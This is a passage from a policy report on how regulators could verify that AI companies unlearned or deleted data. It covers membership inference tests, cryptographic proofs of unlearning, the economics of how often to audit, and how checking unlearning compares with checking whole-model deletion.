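Without marks, an auditor can try membership inference. The auditor might compare how well the model predicts a text with how well a similar model, never trained on that text, predicts it. An unusually good prediction suggests that the text was in the training data. Google Research notes that auditors often can't see a model's internal workings or its original training data, so they have to query the model and analyse its answers statistically.

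Membership inference, which tests whether a text was in a model's training data, works poorly for one document that a large language model saw once. In *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025) trained more than 4,000 models for comparison, with between 10 million and 1 billion weights. They measured how often the test gave a text from the training data a higher score than one from outside it. Guessing would achieve this 50% of the time. Under ordinary training conditions, the test achieved it less than 70% of the time for every size of model, and about 55% of the time for the largest.

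In *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence*, Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues (2026) ran the test under better conditions than a regulator would normally have. They prepared 7,814 pairs of similar documents and flipped a coin to choose one from each pair. They then repeated the final 50 billion tokens of the original training of OLMo 2 1B, an open language model, with the chosen documents replacing a small part of the data. They could compare the result with the published model, which was trained on the same data in the same order apart from the replacements.

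With the threshold set to wrongly flag 1% of unused documents, the main test caught only 3.8% of new documents that the model had seen once. A version the researchers added later, with a separate threshold for each type of document, caught 31.4%.

If a company claimed to have unlearned 500 documents but had done nothing, a regulator running the main test would see it flag about 19 documents and pass the other 481. If the company had properly retrained without the documents, the test would still flag about five. A pass for any one document is therefore almost no evidence that the company unlearned it.

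The test works much better on a collection. Banaei and colleagues calculated that 13 matched pairs would give an 80% chance of detecting that a model had trained on a collection, with a 5% chance of a false alarm. An auditor who could compare the model only with its version from before the final stage would need 87 pairs. This is encouraging for orders about a whole company's data, but the auditor also needs similar documents that the company definitely didn't use. A publisher might have unpublished manuscripts by the same authors, but an app's users are less likely to have a suitable set of photos that they never uploaded.

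Documents are also easier to detect when they are repeated in the training data. The test began to detect most scientific papers somewhere between four and eight repetitions. The later training that turns a language model into a chatbot left 89% of the average effect in place, so a regulator could still find evidence in the released product.

Models fine-tuned on a small dataset are easier to test. *Powerful Training-Free Membership Inference Against Autoregressive Language Models* (2026) reports identifying 66.3% of the training examples in a fine-tuned version of GPT-2, an older language model, at a 1% false positive rate. An earlier method identified 17.5%. The new test needs only the original GPT-2 for comparison, which a regulator could easily get.

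Even a test that works well in experiments may be hard to defend in court. Zhang, Das and colleagues (2024) argue in *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained On Your Data* that the accuser must show how rarely the test flags a model that never used the data. An outsider can't measure this because they don't know exactly what was in the training set and can't retrain a large model without the disputed data. Zhang and colleagues accept three kinds of evidence as sound: specially planted data, watermarked data, and training data extracted from the model.

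*Revisiting the LiRA Membership Inference Attack Under Realistic Assumptions* (2026) found that positive results from the test Hayes and colleagues used became much less reliable when the model was trained to avoid memorising its data and only a small share of the tested records had been used in training. The scores were still useful for ranking records by how likely they were to have been in the training data. An investigator could use such a ranking to decide which records to ask the company about.

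All of these tests are more useful against a careless company than a deceptive one. *Rethinking the Verification of Machine Unlearning* (Zhou, Zhu and Liu, 2026) shows that verification tests based on a model's outputs are unreliable when the provider is dishonest. The paper's alternative compares the internal values of the original and unlearned models, so the verifier has to be able to run both. To use it, a regulator would need the original model held in escrow until the check was finished.

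### Cryptographic proofs of unlearning

A company could also use the zero-knowledge proofs described in section 8. It would first publish a commitment, a short fingerprint of the data and weights that prevents the company from changing them later. *zkUnlearner* (2025) explains how the company can then turn a proof of training into a proof of unlearning by retraining the model without the data and issuing a new proof for that training.

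According to *A Framework for Cryptographic Verifiability of End-to-End AI Pipelines*, the first such system produced three proofs: one for the original training, one for the unlearning, and one showing that the deleted record was no longer in the dataset. The third proof covers only that exact record. If the company removed a person's photo but kept a cropped copy, the proof could still be valid while the person's face remained in the dataset. The regulator would need to know about every copy and check for each one.

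These proofs are quick to check but slow to produce. Xia, Xu and Wang (2026), in *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI*, review how long they take to produce for language models with 3 to 13 billion weights. The figures are for LoRA, a type of fine-tuning that trains a small add-on and leaves the original weights unchanged. *VeriLoRA* (2025) introduced proofs for this method. Proving a single training step took 122 to 249 seconds on one data-centre chip, about 1,000 times as long as the step itself. At 249 seconds per step, proving 1,000 steps would take almost three days.

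A company that used unlawful data only to fine-tune a model could discard the old add-on, train a new one on lawful data, and prove each step. But the proof would not show what data went into the original weights, so it would not help if unlawful data was used to train them.

Proving the full training of a large language model is still impractical. *zkLLMPoT* instead proves how well a finished model predicts text that an auditor chooses. For a model with 13 billion weights, proving the main operations took 131 seconds. An auditor could use this to confirm, without seeing the weights, that a particular model is bad at predicting a novel it was meant to forget. But this tests only the model's behaviour and doesn't show which data the company trained on.

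Another option is to prove that the company applied an agreed approximate method. Maheri, Cotterill and colleagues (2025), in *ZK-APEX*, produced such a proof in about two hours for an image classifier. Their method sets selected weights to zero and adjusts others to limit the damage. They designed it for a company to check whether its customers have unlearned data from personalised copies of its model, but a regulator could do this check instead. They also tried the unlearning method on a language model with 125 million weights, but the model recovered only about 70% of its original accuracy.

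The proof shows that the company applied the method correctly, not that the method removed the data's influence. Approximate methods often fail to remove it in language models (see section 9). A regulator would therefore need separate evidence that the method works before accepting a proof that the company used it.

Secure hardware is a faster alternative, but the regulator has to trust the chip's manufacturer instead of the mathematics.

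### How often to audit

Because no single test is conclusive, a regulator also has to decide how many to pay for. *Governing AI Forgetting* (Lin, Ding and colleagues, 2026) treats this as a game between an auditor and a company that receives deletion requests.

The company chooses how thoroughly to unlearn, measured by ε, as in certified removal. Lower values mean more thorough removal but a less accurate model. The auditor chooses the number of inspections, *m*, and pays a fixed cost, *c*, for each. If the company fails any inspection, it pays a fine, *p*, and has to unlearn more thoroughly. The auditor wants better unlearning, but also wants the fines to exceed the cost of inspections.

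In the simplest version of the model, the chance of catching the company is 1 − e^(−*mε*). The best number of inspections for a given ε is then

*m* = (1/ε) × ln(*pε*/*c*),

where ln is the natural logarithm. If *pε* is no greater than *c*, the auditor does not inspect at all. With a fine 20 times the cost of an inspection, this gives:

| Company's ε | Best number of inspections | Chance of catching the company |
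|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0 | 0% |
| 0.1 | 6.9 | 50% |
| 0.5 | 4.6 | 90% |
| 1 | 3.0 | 95% |

The number of inspections rises and then falls, because very poor unlearning is easy to detect. When people ask for more data to be deleted, thorough unlearning damages the model more, so the company does it less thoroughly. The paper's most surprising result is that if fines are high and the company has to delete a large share of its data, the auditor can inspect less often and still catch more violations. In a simulation with a fine of 20 times the inspection cost, this began when deletions reached about 4.5% of the company's data. If fines are low, the auditor should inspect more as requests increase.

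Lin and colleagues also compare secret audit plans with announced ones. In their model, the auditor always does better overall by announcing the number of inspections in advance, because the company then considers that number when deciding how thoroughly to unlearn. But an auditor that cares mostly about income from fines would announce fewer inspections and accept worse unlearning. Raising the fine also has less effect the higher it already is.

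These results generously assume that the auditor knows how much data the company has to delete and how unlearning affects the model's accuracy, that it has the best test theoretically possible, and that each inspection is independent of the others. Lin and colleagues acknowledge that repeated tests of the same model may make the same mistakes, so seven inspections could be much less effective than the formula suggests. They ran their experiments on a digit classifier with 7,850 weights. The poor results of membership inference suggest that an auditor would catch far fewer violations with a large language model.

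The paper also assumes that the auditor treats fines as income. An auditor that doesn't do so has no reason to stop inspecting just because fines no longer cover the cost of inspections. The paper is therefore better evidence for announcing a plan and setting a meaningful fine than for any particular number of inspections.

### Unlearning and whole-model deletion compared

Lin and colleagues point out that an auditor can check deletion from a database with certainty, but can verify unlearning only with some probability. Verifying the deletion of a whole model falls between the two, because an inspector can check known drives but can't rule out a copy elsewhere.

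| What the regulator has | Whole-model deletion | Unlearning |
|---|---|---|
| Only the product's answers | Can look for signs of the old model, if someone saved its fingerprint | Can look for marked or memorised data, but a clean result proves little |
| The current product's weights | Can test for descent from the old model, if someone kept its weights | Can't establish which data the company used |
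| The company's systems and earlier records | Can trace known copies and watch technicians erase them | Can also rerun samples of the training to check that the company left the data out |
| Control over the systems since before training | Can come close to proving that no copy remains | Can come close to proving exact unlearning, if it also knows where all the data came from |

Unlearning is generally harder to check than deletion, because it involves most of the same work and more, as section 6 explained. Suppose the regulator in section 8 had let Halden keep its face recognition model, V3, on condition that the model unlearned the family album photos. The regulator would have to check that Halden had destroyed the original V3 and its copies, and also examine the unlearned version. A lineage test could not show that the photos had been unlearned, because an unlearned model is supposed to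 descend from the original.

The difference is smaller if Halden deletes V3 and trains a replacement. The regulator then has to check that Halden didn't use the album photos again, which is as hard as checking exact unlearning. But it can at least compare the two sets of weights to find out whether the replacement started from V3.

Unlearning is about as easy to check as deletion when the company only has to discard a separate sub-model. If Halden had trained one sub-model on the album photos and the others only on licensed pictures, an inspector could watch the company erase the first and check that the product no longer used it. To rely on this, the regulator would need records, made at the time of training, of which photos went into each sub-model.
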